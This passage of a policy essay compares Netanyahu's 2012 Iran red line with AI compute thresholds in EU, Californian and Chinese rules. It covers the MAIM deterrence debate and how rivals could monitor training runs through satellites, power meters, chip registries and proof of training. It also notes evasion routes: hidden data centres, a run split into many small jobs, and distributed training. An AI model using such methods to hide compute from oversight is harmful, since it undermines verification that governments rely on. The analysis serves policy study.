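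It isn't certain that the red line caused Iran's restraint. Iran said it needed the oxide to fuel research reactors, but Hibbs found it was making far more than its working reactor required. Some Western officials believed Iran was converting the gas to avoid an attack, and the timing fits, because the stock's growth began to slow in the second half of 2012. The Forward's *Obama Won’t Trip Over Netanyahu’s Iran ‘Red Line’* reported that by 2013 several Israeli officials privately thought the confrontation had been put off, perhaps indefinitely.

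On the most favourable reading, the line worked. Netanyahu had predicted it would buy time for sanctions and diplomacy, and in November 2013 Iran signed an interim agreement with six powers. By July 2014 it had diluted or converted all 209.1 kilograms of its remaining uranium gas enriched to 20 per cent (World Nuclear News' *Iran eliminates 20% enriched uranium inventory* (2014)).

Yet Netanyahu called the agreement a "historic mistake". Allison reasonably thought that Netanyahu, by his own measure, should have welcomed it. But the agreement removed the stock and left Iran with its centrifuges, and Netanyahu's reaction suggests that the measure had never captured what he feared. Even an official red line, drawn by the prime minister himself, was a poor guide to his danger line.

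President Barack Obama of the United States, Israel's closest ally, drew his red line at an Iranian nuclear weapon, while Netanyahu drew his at the capability to make one. The political scientists Hymans and Gratias attribute the difference to a technical assumption that a country with enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb practically has the bomb. Lebovic adds that Israel was less able than the United States to destroy buried plants, so it would have had to act sooner.

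Lebovic also thinks the argument over kilograms obscured the real disagreement, which was about what Iran wanted. Japan has a more developed nuclear industry than Iran, but nobody threatens to bomb it. By the end of 2021, after the United States had left the later nuclear deal, Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent. Brewer and Miller (2021) were still asking in *A Redline for Iran?* which Iranian advance Washington would use force to prevent. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, nearly thirteen years after the speech.

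### Can anyone draw such a line for AI?

Critics of MAIM, the proposal that states threaten to sabotage each other's bids for AI dominance, doubt that it has a usable red line. David Abecassis makes this case in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that warns of human extinction from AI. He sets out seven conditions for deterrence. The rival must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing the line, and the state drawing the line must be able to monitor it and communicate it clearly. The rival must believe that this state is able and willing to carry out its threat. The threatened harm must outweigh what the rival stands to gain, and the rival must be an actor that responds to such incentives.

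The proposal's best-known red line is what its supporters call an intelligence recursion, in which many AI systems do AI research without people. Abecassis objects that this line falls at about the latest point at which anyone could react. He also thinks a rival could reach it in steps too small to justify an attack. A laboratory might have AI do 90 per cent of its research in spring, 95 per cent in summer and 98 per cent in autumn, and no date would stand out as the start of full automation. The last steps could matter most, because if the work left to people sets the pace, those three stages allow research to go up to 10, 20 and 50 times as fast.

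A line drawn earlier, at the abilities that make a recursion possible, would also catch commercially valuable work, because a model that is better at ordinary programming is probably better at AI research too. Developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be, and they can improve it after training. A foreign government would have to track these abilities from outside.

Supporters of MAIM suggest that a state could threaten sabotage to make its rival accept inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because the state needs the inspections to know when its threat applies. Abecassis also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. A delay may do little to deter a rival that could gain lasting dominance.

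Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, visible as it arrives and traceable to its source. Both sides know that the victim can expect its own missiles to survive and hit their targets. AI development has no equivalent of a launch. Wildeford and Delaney add that governments now regard training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as outrageous, and that MAIM would work only if governments changed both views.

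Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the nuclear comparison sets the wrong standard, since MAIM does not rely on retaliation. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. More fundamentally, they deny that deterrence needs an exact line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has tested the limit by taking down the power grid. States can begin with a rough limit, discuss particular developments as they arise, and use small acts of sabotage as a warning if talking fails. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that some limits, such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), are too vague to use.

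Wildeford and Delaney use the same American threat to argue the opposite. If Washington might answer a serious cyberattack with nuclear weapons, China would have to think very hard before sabotaging an American data centre. Both arguments can be right, in which case vague threats do deter, and they also deter the sabotage that MAIM depends on.

The power grid is also an easier case than AI research. Everyone would recognise a blackout, even if they disagreed about how large it must be to justify a nuclear strike, but with automated research they may not agree that anything has happened. Continuing talks could reduce that disagreement, and Hendrycks and Khoja are right that states needn't settle every detail in advance. But their method requires two governments to talk frankly about their most secret projects, and a state that can't get such talks has few alternatives.

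As a fallback, Abecassis proposes drawing lines earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, which outsiders could monitor more easily. He accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits. Of the proposals in the MAIM debate, this is the closest to the compute thresholds in law, but none of these essays discusses the European or Californian figures, so applying the essays' standards to the statutes is an inference.

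### "Look here" and "stop here"

The thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations subject developers to scrutiny but do not forbid them to go further. A developer breaks the law only by neglecting the duties that follow. Similarly, a traveller may bring any amount of cash into the United States but must declare it if it exceeds $10,000. A drink-driving limit is different, because a driver who is over it has already broken the law.

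The table compares the thresholds with Israel's line on each of Abecassis's conditions.

| Condition | Israel's line, 2012 | EU and California thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| No way to the feared result without crossing | Failed: Iran could use 3.5% uranium or plutonium | Fail: developers can gain ability without more training compute |
| The state can monitor it | Mostly met at declared plants, thanks to inspectors | Depends on what developers report |
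| Clear communication | Partly met: a public line, but no official weight or stated response | Met for the number; no demand on any foreign state |
| Believable ability to act | Doubtful against buried plants | No threat to a foreign state |
| Believable will to act | Weakened by earlier lines | No threat to a foreign state |
| Cost outweighs gain | Possibly, if an attack would have worked | Fines on companies, none on states |
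| Rival responds to costs | Apparently met | Untested |

A red line needs a threat, and the lack of one against rivals is the plainest way these thresholds fail. The only penalties in these laws are fines on developers. If a Chinese laboratory that sold nothing in Europe or the United States trained a model with 10^28 operations, neither law would require any official to respond. A more exact number would not help, because the laws don't say what a government would do to a rival that crossed it.

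The compute thresholds avoid one of the four weaknesses that Altman and Miller describe, because 10^26 operations is a precise figure. But they are arbitrary. A model trained with 1.01 × 10^26 operations is not noticeably different from one trained with 0.99 × 10^26, and no government would risk a war over the difference. The thresholds are also badly incomplete, because better algorithms, distillation and heavy computation when the model is run all give a developer more capability for the same amount of training compute.

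A threshold that only triggers scrutiny can still help a government set a limit that a rival must not cross. Netanyahu told the General Assembly that his figures came from public reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors counted Iran's uranium. The agency had no military power, and its accounting rules did not forbid Iran to own 250 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 per cent, but its counts enabled Israel to draw a red line. Reports on large training runs might one day help a government set a real limit in the same way, but that government would have to announce the limit itself.

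### Could the numbers help as focal points or as evidence?

The best defence of the thresholds comes from Schelling's theory of focal points. A focal point is the answer that each side expects the other to think of, even if it isn't the right one. If two frightened governments needed a limit on training in a hurry, their officials would already know 10^25 and 10^26 from existing laws, and people tend to settle on round numbers. Similarly, in August 1945, two American officers working late at night with a map proposed the 38th parallel as the boundary between the American and Soviet zones in Korea. The line shaped the division of the peninsula even though it followed no river or mountain range.

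But the 38th parallel was a single line with armies on either side, whereas the laws contain two numbers a factor of ten apart. Each government might therefore expect the other to choose the one it prefers. Round numbers also make it hard to raise a limit slightly. If a limit of 10^26 became untenable, the next conspicuous figure would be 10^27, ten times as high.

The thresholds are also losing any force they might have had as limits. A rival that mistook 10^26 for a stopping point would see American companies pass it repeatedly with no reaction from Washington. It might conclude that the United States ignores its own limits, as Iran could have concluded about Israel. If Washington later wanted to stop development at some amount of compute, it would do better to choose a number that nobody had crossed.

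The laws are some evidence of domestic concern, and Fearon's distinction between tying hands and sinking costs helps to show how much. They tie no government's hands towards a rival, because no leader has promised to halt anything at 10^25 or 10^26 and none would be embarrassed when a model passed those thresholds. They do sink some costs, but these fall mostly on companies, and in California they are small. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the largest fine for a violation of SB 53 is about a seventieth of the computing cost of one run at the threshold. A government determined to win a race could impose such a law without slowing down. The European law is a somewhat better signal, since its fines grow with a company's turnover and some member states have wanted relief from it. But Europe is not leading the race, so it gives up less by showing restraint.

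Even a weak signal can help. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a government would hold back if others did. If such a government is twice as likely to pass a law of this kind as one that would race regardless, seeing the law pass should raise the rival's estimate to about 46 per cent. That is more than enough for mutual restraint in Katzke and Futerman's original trust dilemma, but slightly too little in the version where winning alone looks nearly as good as stopping together. The factor of two is only a guess, and it is probably too high for the United States, where the law was passed by California rather than the federal government.

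### What a line implies about everything below it

A threat to punish a rival for crossing a line implies that the rival won't be punished for staying below it, so a numerical threshold can also do harm by making everything below it look permitted. Lebovic warns that if a red line is explicit, the target knows it can "snuggle up to the line". He thinks this is one reason the Obama administration avoided being specific about Iran.

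The AI laws do not call smaller models safe, and lawmakers in Brussels and Sacramento recognised that some could be dangerous. But a company planning its next training run will look at the threshold, because its legal duties depend on it. A foreign ministry that wanted to show good behaviour without giving up much might look at it too.

Any threshold means paying less attention to what falls below it. A regulator that treated every model as suspect would have no time for the most powerful ones, and a state that objected to every foreign data centre would soon be ignored. This is a good reason for a domestic threshold to exempt most developers, but it is a weaker reason between rivals, because they have no regulator to catch what the threshold misses.

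Iran's centrifuges show how that could go wrong. Suppose a laboratory kept every training run at 9 × 10^25 operations, just under California's threshold, while better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every eight months. After two years, its newest model would match one trained today with about 7 × 10^26 operations. The laboratory would have stayed under the limit, as Iran did with its 20 per cent uranium, and a rival that watched only training compute would have seen no change.

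## Can a rival tell when a threshold has been crossed?

A foreign government can track a laboratory's training compute only if somebody publishes the figure or its own analysts can estimate it. The laws require very little public disclosure, most leading developers no longer disclose the figure, and outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

### What the laws make public

The EU and California collect more than they publish. Besides notifying the Commission, a developer in the EU must record the training compute in its technical documentation, which it gives to the AI Office on request. The public list of systemic-risk models need not include that figure. A model can also be listed without having crossed the threshold, because the Commission can designate models below it.

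California does not require a developer to tell anyone that it has crossed 10^26 operations. The first public sign is the transparency report that comes with a new frontier model. That report must cover things like the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions, but not its training compute. A company that keeps a model for its own researchers doesn't have to publish one. SB 53 also exempts incident reports and large developers' summaries of internal-use risks from the state's public records law. Yet a rival would probably most want to know about an unreleased model that speeds up AI research.

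*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) examined 13 developers and found that only two, IBM and the business-software company Writer, disclosed the compute used in their flagship model's final training run. IBM said its final pre-training run cost $2 million, and Writer said it spent about $6 million on compute. At Heim and Koessler's prices, those sums would buy roughly 3 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24 operations, so both models were probably below even the EU's threshold.

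OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral earned no points on any of the index's nine questions about compute. In general, the developers thought to use the most compute disclosed the least about it. Seven companies submitted reports to the index in 2025, down from 14 the year before. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest systems. Without parameter counts and dataset sizes, outsiders cannot use the formula based on parameters and tokens.

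### Estimating a run from its hardware

Outsiders can instead estimate a training run's compute by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, their utilisation and the length of the run. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical for large training runs.

Suppose a rival knows that a laboratory has 100,000 H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 per cent utilisation, the chips together perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second. They would reach 10^25 operations in just under three days and 10^26 in about 29. But the rival probably doesn't know the utilisation, or how many of the chips are training the model rather than answering users' questions.

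| Utilisation | Share of chips training the model | Days to 10^25 | Days to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | All | 2.3 | 23 |
| 40% | All | 2.9 | 29 |
| 30% | All | 3.9 | 39 |
| 40% | Half | 5.8 | 58 |
| 30% | Half | 7.7 | 77 |
| 30% | A tenth | 39 | 386 |

If the rival watched the chips run for 60 days, it could be sure that they had done enough work to pass the EU's threshold, but it could not tell whether they had passed California's, which the laboratory would have crossed in the first four cases but not in the last two.

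The lower shares are realistic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about equally between serving users and research and development in 2025. Most research and development spending goes on experiments, synthetic data and models that are never released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share spent on the final runs of released models at about 10 per cent for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12 and 23 per cent for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax in slightly later periods. These are shares of spending, so the shares of computing operations may differ.

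Epoch AI expects 90 per cent of the estimates it labels "confident" to be within a factor of 3 of the truth, "likely" ones within a factor of 10 and "speculative" ones within a factor of 31. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26, is speculative, so the true figure could be anywhere from 5 × 10^24, half the EU's threshold, to nearly 5 × 10^27, more than 40 times California's.

A rival that hopes to act before a developer crosses a threshold could also have very little time. On Epoch AI's median estimate, OpenAI had the use of computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. No company would put all of that into one run, since its products would go offline, but doing so at 40 per cent utilisation would have taken OpenAI to 10^25 operations in four hours and to 10^26 in 40 hours.

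### What satellites and power meters reveal

Large data centres are hard to hide, mainly because of their cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes finding sites through news reports and satellite images, then using the images, building permits and company statements to estimate each site's power and computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a site in Nebraska has 237 megawatts of power capacity and computing capacity equivalent to 199,000 H100s. But it names Google DeepMind as the user only speculatively, and a satellite image of a data centre cannot show whether its chips are training a model or answering questions.

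Satellite images are a useful check on what companies announce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared announcements with images of xAI's Colossus site in Memphis and a Khazna site in the United Arab Emirates, and found inconsistencies at both. Outside researchers can also study Chinese sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a November 2026 report on Huawei's data centre at Horinger.

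Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. They rely on one study, in which an image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed every one below it. The table combines their descriptions with the time each site would need at 40 per cent utilisation.

| H100s or equivalent | What shows from outside | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
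|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large cooling plant | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, odd for a building of its size | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 years | 79 years |

California's threshold of 10^26 operations is easier to police than the EU's 10^25. A site that looks like a hospital could cross the EU's threshold within a year but would need eight years to reach California's. Lowering a threshold to keep up with better training methods would make it track danger more closely, but a rival would find it harder to tell when it had been crossed. If a developer can now match a 2023 model trained with 10^25 operations using only about 4.4 × 10^23, a thousand chips could do the job in under two weeks.

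Electricity records don't solve this. A 10-megawatt site draws power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. Ansari notes that observers can't tell AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling by its power use, and that no published study has measured how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm.

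A state might also hide a site on purpose. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI can trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They think hiding 100,000 chips in one place would be difficult but cannot rule it out. A hidden site of that size could cross California's threshold in a month.

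### The observability objection

MAIM depends on this kind of observation, because a state can't sabotage a bid for dominance it hasn't noticed. In August 2025 Arnold, a guest author at AI Frontiers, argued that neither the United States nor China could watch the other reliably enough. Arnold thinks the proposal relies too heavily on chips, compute and data centres and could miss a better algorithm. Progress might also be too fast and spread across too many laboratories for intelligence agencies to follow.

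Arnold's main example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. DeepSeek gave much of the credit to better algorithms. The company built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with only about a third of the compute set by the EU's threshold. Better monitoring of compute would not have prevented the surprise, because even an American inspector with a perfect meter in DeepSeek's data centre would have correctly reported that the company was far below 10^26.

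A false alarm could start a conflict. Arnold imagines that China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud service and Washington mistakes this for a superintelligence project. Such mistakes would be common even with good instruments, because most large computing jobs are harmless. Suppose a detector is right 95 per cent of the time and that 100 of every 10,000 jobs are forbidden training runs. It would catch 95 of those runs but also flag 495 harmless jobs, so about five alarms in six would be false.

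A frightened government may act before it knows whether an alarm is real or false. If each side expects the other to attack on suspicion, each has a reason to attack first. Spying could add to the tension, since an agent who can measure a rival's progress can also steal the methods behind it. A state that feared sabotage would also have good reason to spread false information to make its progress look slower.

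As a partial answer, MAIM's supporters want states to develop ways to tell destabilising projects from ordinary ones, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs a chatbot. They expect AI to help with verification once development becomes less centralised. Arnold replies that these tools don't exist and may come too late. The supporters have a stronger case for human sources. An engineer who defects can explain what a project is for, which counting chips can't reveal, and Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, see no technological obstacle to using spies or whistleblowers. But a government that relied on defectors would learn about a rival's intentions, and the exact compute figure would hardly matter to it.

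### Which checks are ready

The existing rules rely on figures that developers report themselves. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-level methods that might replace or check those reports, and rated each by how close it is to use. These are some of them:

| Readiness | Methods | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing records; inspections of data centres | Records cover one company at a time; inspections need many people and the host's consent |
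| Near term | Locating a chip by timing its replies to trusted servers; a registry of chips | Neither shows what a chip is computing |
| Needs research | Tamper-resistant counters on chips; proof of training | No working prototypes |
| Speculative | Chips that begin a large run only when several governments approve it | No prototype, and no agreed way to choose the governments |

The most direct solution would be an operation counter on each chip. H100s already have such counters, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and an owner might tamper with them through the chip's built-in software. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop a secure version, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. If they started at the end of 2026, governments could rely on it between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

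Proof of training is meant to catch false reports. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training and records the data it used. An inspector then repeats a few short stretches of the run and checks that each one leads from one saved copy to the next. This could expose a developer that lied about a declared run, but it would not reveal a secret one.

Reviewers disagree somewhat about how much of this technology a treaty needs. Ansari argues that the most useful methods for checking compliance are also the least mature. Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic could already control the sites a government knows about, because inspectors could always have the power cut if they were unsure. They see finding hidden sites as the weak point. Much of the difference is about secrecy. States could begin inspections soon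 if they let foreigners near their most valuable chips, while hardware not yet invented would let them prove what they had done without showing everything.

A developer could also split a training run between sites or cloud companies so that no single part looked large. BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, took about 5.8 × 10^23 operations to train, and a RAND analysis that Ansari cites describes how BLOOM's developers could have disguised the run as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each. EU and California law would both count the combined total, but an outsider who saw only the separate jobs would have to discover that they were part of the same run.

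Distributed training used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange results constantly. Newer methods need far less communication, and the sites in one project, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents this way. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens takes only 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold. It's unclear whether the methods will work as well for the largest models, so for now they undermine a low limit more than a high one.

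### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

The United States and the Soviet Union argued for years over whether one of them had exceeded a numerical limit on nuclear tests. On 3 July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Both governments said they would respect the limit from 1976. They had also agreed to exchange geological data and the measured yields of some past tests, but only after ratification, which did not happen until 1990. Until then, each side had to judge the size of the other's explosions mostly from a distance.

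American seismologists recorded seismic waves from Soviet nuclear tests. To convert a wave's strength into kilotons, they relied heavily on tests in Nevada, where they knew the yields. But the rock deep beneath Nevada is hotter and absorbs more of the waves than the rock beneath the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. A Soviet bomb therefore looked bigger from abroad than an American bomb of the same yield.

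The difference was about 0.3 to 0.4 on the magnitude scale. Because the scale is logarithmic, a tenfold increase in yield adds only about 0.8. An analyst who didn't correct for a difference of 0.35 would therefore overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.8), or about 2.7. A legal test of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 410 kilotons.

American analysts made a correction but disagreed about its size. The Reagan administration repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of likely violations. Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, and others replied that with the right correction the tests were consistent with the limit. In 1986 the CIA changed its method, which lowered its estimates of Soviet yields by about 20 per cent and made the Soviet Union look more compliant, although the treaty's limit was still 150 kilotons. Two years later Congress's Office of Technology Assessment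 also found the Soviet tests consistent with the limit.

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at close range, in Nevada on 17 August and near Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The American team lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and how fast the cable shortened showed how powerful the explosion was. Because the cable was so close to the bomb, the rock between continents did not affect the result. Distant stations recorded the same explosions, so scientists could check their seismic estimates against the on-site measurements.

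A new protocol, signed in June 1990, gave each side the right to measure the other's larger tests in this way. The treaty took effect on 11 December 1990, more than 16 years after Nixon and Brezhnev signed it and seven weeks after the last Soviet nuclear test.

Governments that wanted to share a compute limit would first have to agree on how to count operations. AI chips often multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step. Epoch AI counts this as two operations, but some sources count it as one, so two honest governments could disagree by a factor of two about the same run. They would also need a rule for less precise arithmetic, which chips can do faster. Denain and Wu give Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for China, a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second in one common number format and 1.5 × 10^15 in a less precise one. An outsider who guessed the wrong format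 could misjudge the total by half.

States would also need to allow for small errors. Washington and Moscow had an understanding that one or two slight, accidental breaches of the 150-kiloton limit in a year would not count as violations. The EU's 30 per cent allowance for estimates does something similar for developers, but states have no such understanding with each other about AI thresholds.

Nuclear tests were easier to verify in one respect, because a large underground explosion registered on instruments on other continents whether or not the testing country wanted it known. The two sides at least had a signal to argue about. A training run produces no such signal, so rivals would need something like the cable of 1988 inside each other's data centres from the beginning.

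## Do China's rules draw a comparable line, and could rivals share one?

Two states would have to agree on what to measure before they could put meters in each other's data centres. Until October 2026, China's main AI rules were based on whether a service could influence the Chinese public, not on training compute. China's government then proposed a threshold of 10^26 operations, the same as California's, but only for exporting AI technology.

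### A trigger that depends on the audience

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023 and apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in China. Article 17 requires a company to undergo a state security assessment and register its algorithm before it launches a service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". This roughly means services that can spread opinions or help people organise, and the Measures set no numerical threshold for it.

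This filter is much broader than a compute threshold. Companies had filed 346 services by April 2025, according to *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*, by the independent researcher Hogue-Spears. That is about ten times the number of models worldwide that Epoch AI placed at or above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. Hogue-Spears calls the process intrusive but predictable. The search company Baidu released its Ernie Bot chatbot 16 days after the Measures took effect.

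The Measures do not cover research or a company's internal tools. A Chinese laboratory could train a model with 10^28 operations and use it only for its own research without filing anything under Article 17, while a small public chatbot trained with 10^22 operations might need an assessment. An American official who read Article 17 as a danger line would conclude that Beijing worries about AI content that reaches the public and hardly at all about superintelligence.

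Other Chinese documents suggest broader concerns. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, issued in September 2025, grades systems by how intelligent they are and how widely people use them. It lists loss of control as a risk and calls for circuit breakers under human authority. This is closer to a danger line than anything in the Interim Measures, but the framework is non-binding guidance. In 2025, China added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law instead of passing a separate AI law. The clause, in force since January 2026, promises support for research and closer monitoring of risks but sets no threshold.

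Chinese courts also consider autonomy. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) describes a Supreme People's Court opinion on harm caused by AI. According to the official commentary on the opinion, developers and providers owe a greater duty of care as their software becomes more autonomous. A judge would apply this standard after harm had occurred, so a foreign government could learn little from it about what Beijing would stop beforehand.

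Hogue-Spears expects China to extend its existing filing process if one of its companies builds a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos 5. Regulators could add tests of dangerous capabilities to the security assessment. This would need new technical standards but no new legal theory. China would then have a capability threshold set by the state, which neither California nor the EU has.

### From private talks to a published number

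In June and early July 2026, Chinese officials met leading AI companies to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The Ministry of Commerce led the meetings, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai attended, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. Officials also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences and restricting who could fund AI start-ups. The consultations were still going on later in July, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026).

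Legal scholars were considering similar ideas. In May, participants in a roundtable on open-source AI proposed three tiers, according to The Straits Times report, which draws on a summary in a Supreme People's Court journal. Basic tools would need a simple filing, and more advanced ones would need a security review. Developers could not release the most sensitive frontier models publicly, or could offer them only within China. The report gives no numerical threshold between the tiers.

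On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. The public had until 15 November to comment. Until the revised list takes effect, companies must register before they sell such technology abroad, license it for foreign use or let a foreign owner take control of it.

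Rong (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the Chinese magazine South Reviews, sets out the draft's figures. The core technology of a large model would need an export licence if the model met any one of these conditions:

- it took at least 10^26 floating-point operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capabilities rank among the world's top ten.

A model will often meet the second condition before the first. A mixture-of-experts model might have 2 trillion parameters but use only 60 billion of them for each token. Training it on 30 trillion tokens would take about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, roughly a tenth of the compute threshold. According to Rong, three Chinese models exceed 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten.

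A foreign government can check a parameter limit more easily than a compute limit, at least for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the model can count its parameters. But a parameter limit is a worse guide to ability because it ignores how much text the developer trained the model on. The ranking condition shifts as the leading models improve, as does the EU's comparison with the most advanced models.

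The ministry's list will also change. Its spokesperson said the ministry would adjust the list as technology develops and remove technologies that are no longer advanced, according to CCTV News (央视新闻), in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Two lawyers who took part in the drafting told Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, that officials kept revising the AI criteria over several months to follow the industry (*“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, 2026).

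### What could each side infer?

The draft's exemptions make it very hard to read China's number as a danger line, even though its match with California's might suggest that both governments fear the same thing. The ministry said it had drawn on international practice, and 10^26 was already the best-known American figure.

*商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, Xie and Huang, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, lists three exceptions to the controls. Foreigners could keep using restricted models through apps and online interfaces, because the ministry does not count this as exporting technology. Companies that want to publish a model's weights would get automatic licences, and technology already in the public domain would be exempt. Rong therefore expects little practical effect on open models such as Kimi K3. ERNIE 5.0 does not qualify for the public-domain exemption because Baidu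 has not published its weights. A government that considered every model above 10^26 too dangerous would be unlikely to automatically license the publication of weights, which cannot be recalled once they are online.

Registration has not stopped releases so far. Yuyuan Tantian reports that by late October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then published or licensed their technology abroad.

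China's draft also does not restrict training. A company could train a model with 10^28 operations in Shanghai without an export licence, as long as the technology stayed in China. The rule is therefore about keeping an advantage, as recent events also suggest. Rong links the rule to Manus, an AI agent company that began in China, moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta. In April 2026, China's planning agency ordered the parties to undo the deal.

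An American analyst would learn more about China's fears from the items it would ban outright than from the 10^26 threshold. None of these items depends on training compute. They include software that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, models trained on what China classifies as core national data, and high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. The ministry says it wants to control malicious code because criminals or hostile groups could use it to attack sensitive systems. It also wants AI to remain under human control and offers to work with other countries on the risks of proliferation and loss of control.

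Both China and the United States used a computing threshold to decide which technology to guard, and both made exceptions for friendly countries. The Chinese outlet Yuyuan Tantian therefore overstates the difference when it contrasts China's objective, measurable criteria with the Biden administration's January 2025 export rule, which sorted destinations by how sensitive Washington considered them. The American rule also had a threshold of 10^26 operations, for closed model weights, and China's draft promises easier treatment for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed.

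The Chinese government seems to have learned more from Mythos, an American AI model, than from any American law. Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Mythos could exploit software flaws and that the US government might use it against China. They could not have learned this from California's threshold, because Mythos was only one of many models likely to exceed it.

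China and the United States now share a threshold of 10^26, which makes it a more obvious focal point than the EU's 10^25. But American developers passed it long ago, and neither country has suggested that anyone should stop at that level.

### Why treaty drafts differ a thousandfold

Several groups have proposed international agreements that would forbid large training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals in July 2026 and found that four, all from 2025, specify a compute threshold. Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted an agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. Al Ramiah and colleagues designed a "pause button" for computing. Andrea Miotti and colleagues wrote *A Narrow Path*, and Anthony Aguirre wrote *Keep the Future Human*.

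| Proposal | Training ban | Licence or monitoring | Computing speed, in operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | Monitoring from 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | Licence from 10^17, ban from 10^19 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | Licence from 10^18, ban from 10^20 |

A training run of 5 × 10^26 operations would be illegal under the first two proposals and would need a licence under the others. The proposals may differ slightly less than this suggests, because Al Ramiah and colleagues describe 10^25 as an example of an "initial ceiling" that would trigger more scrutiny, while Koopmanschap, who helped write both papers, lists it as a ban.

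Much of the difference probably comes from whether the authors wanted to freeze AI development or leave it some room to advance. A limit of 10^24 is under a third of the training compute DeepSeek-V3 required in 2024, so it would have stopped developers from repeating work they had already done. A limit of 10^27 was about twice the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in early 2025. If the largest runs have grown fourfold a year since then, they would now be close to 6 × 10^27, and even the loosest ban would require developers to scale them back.

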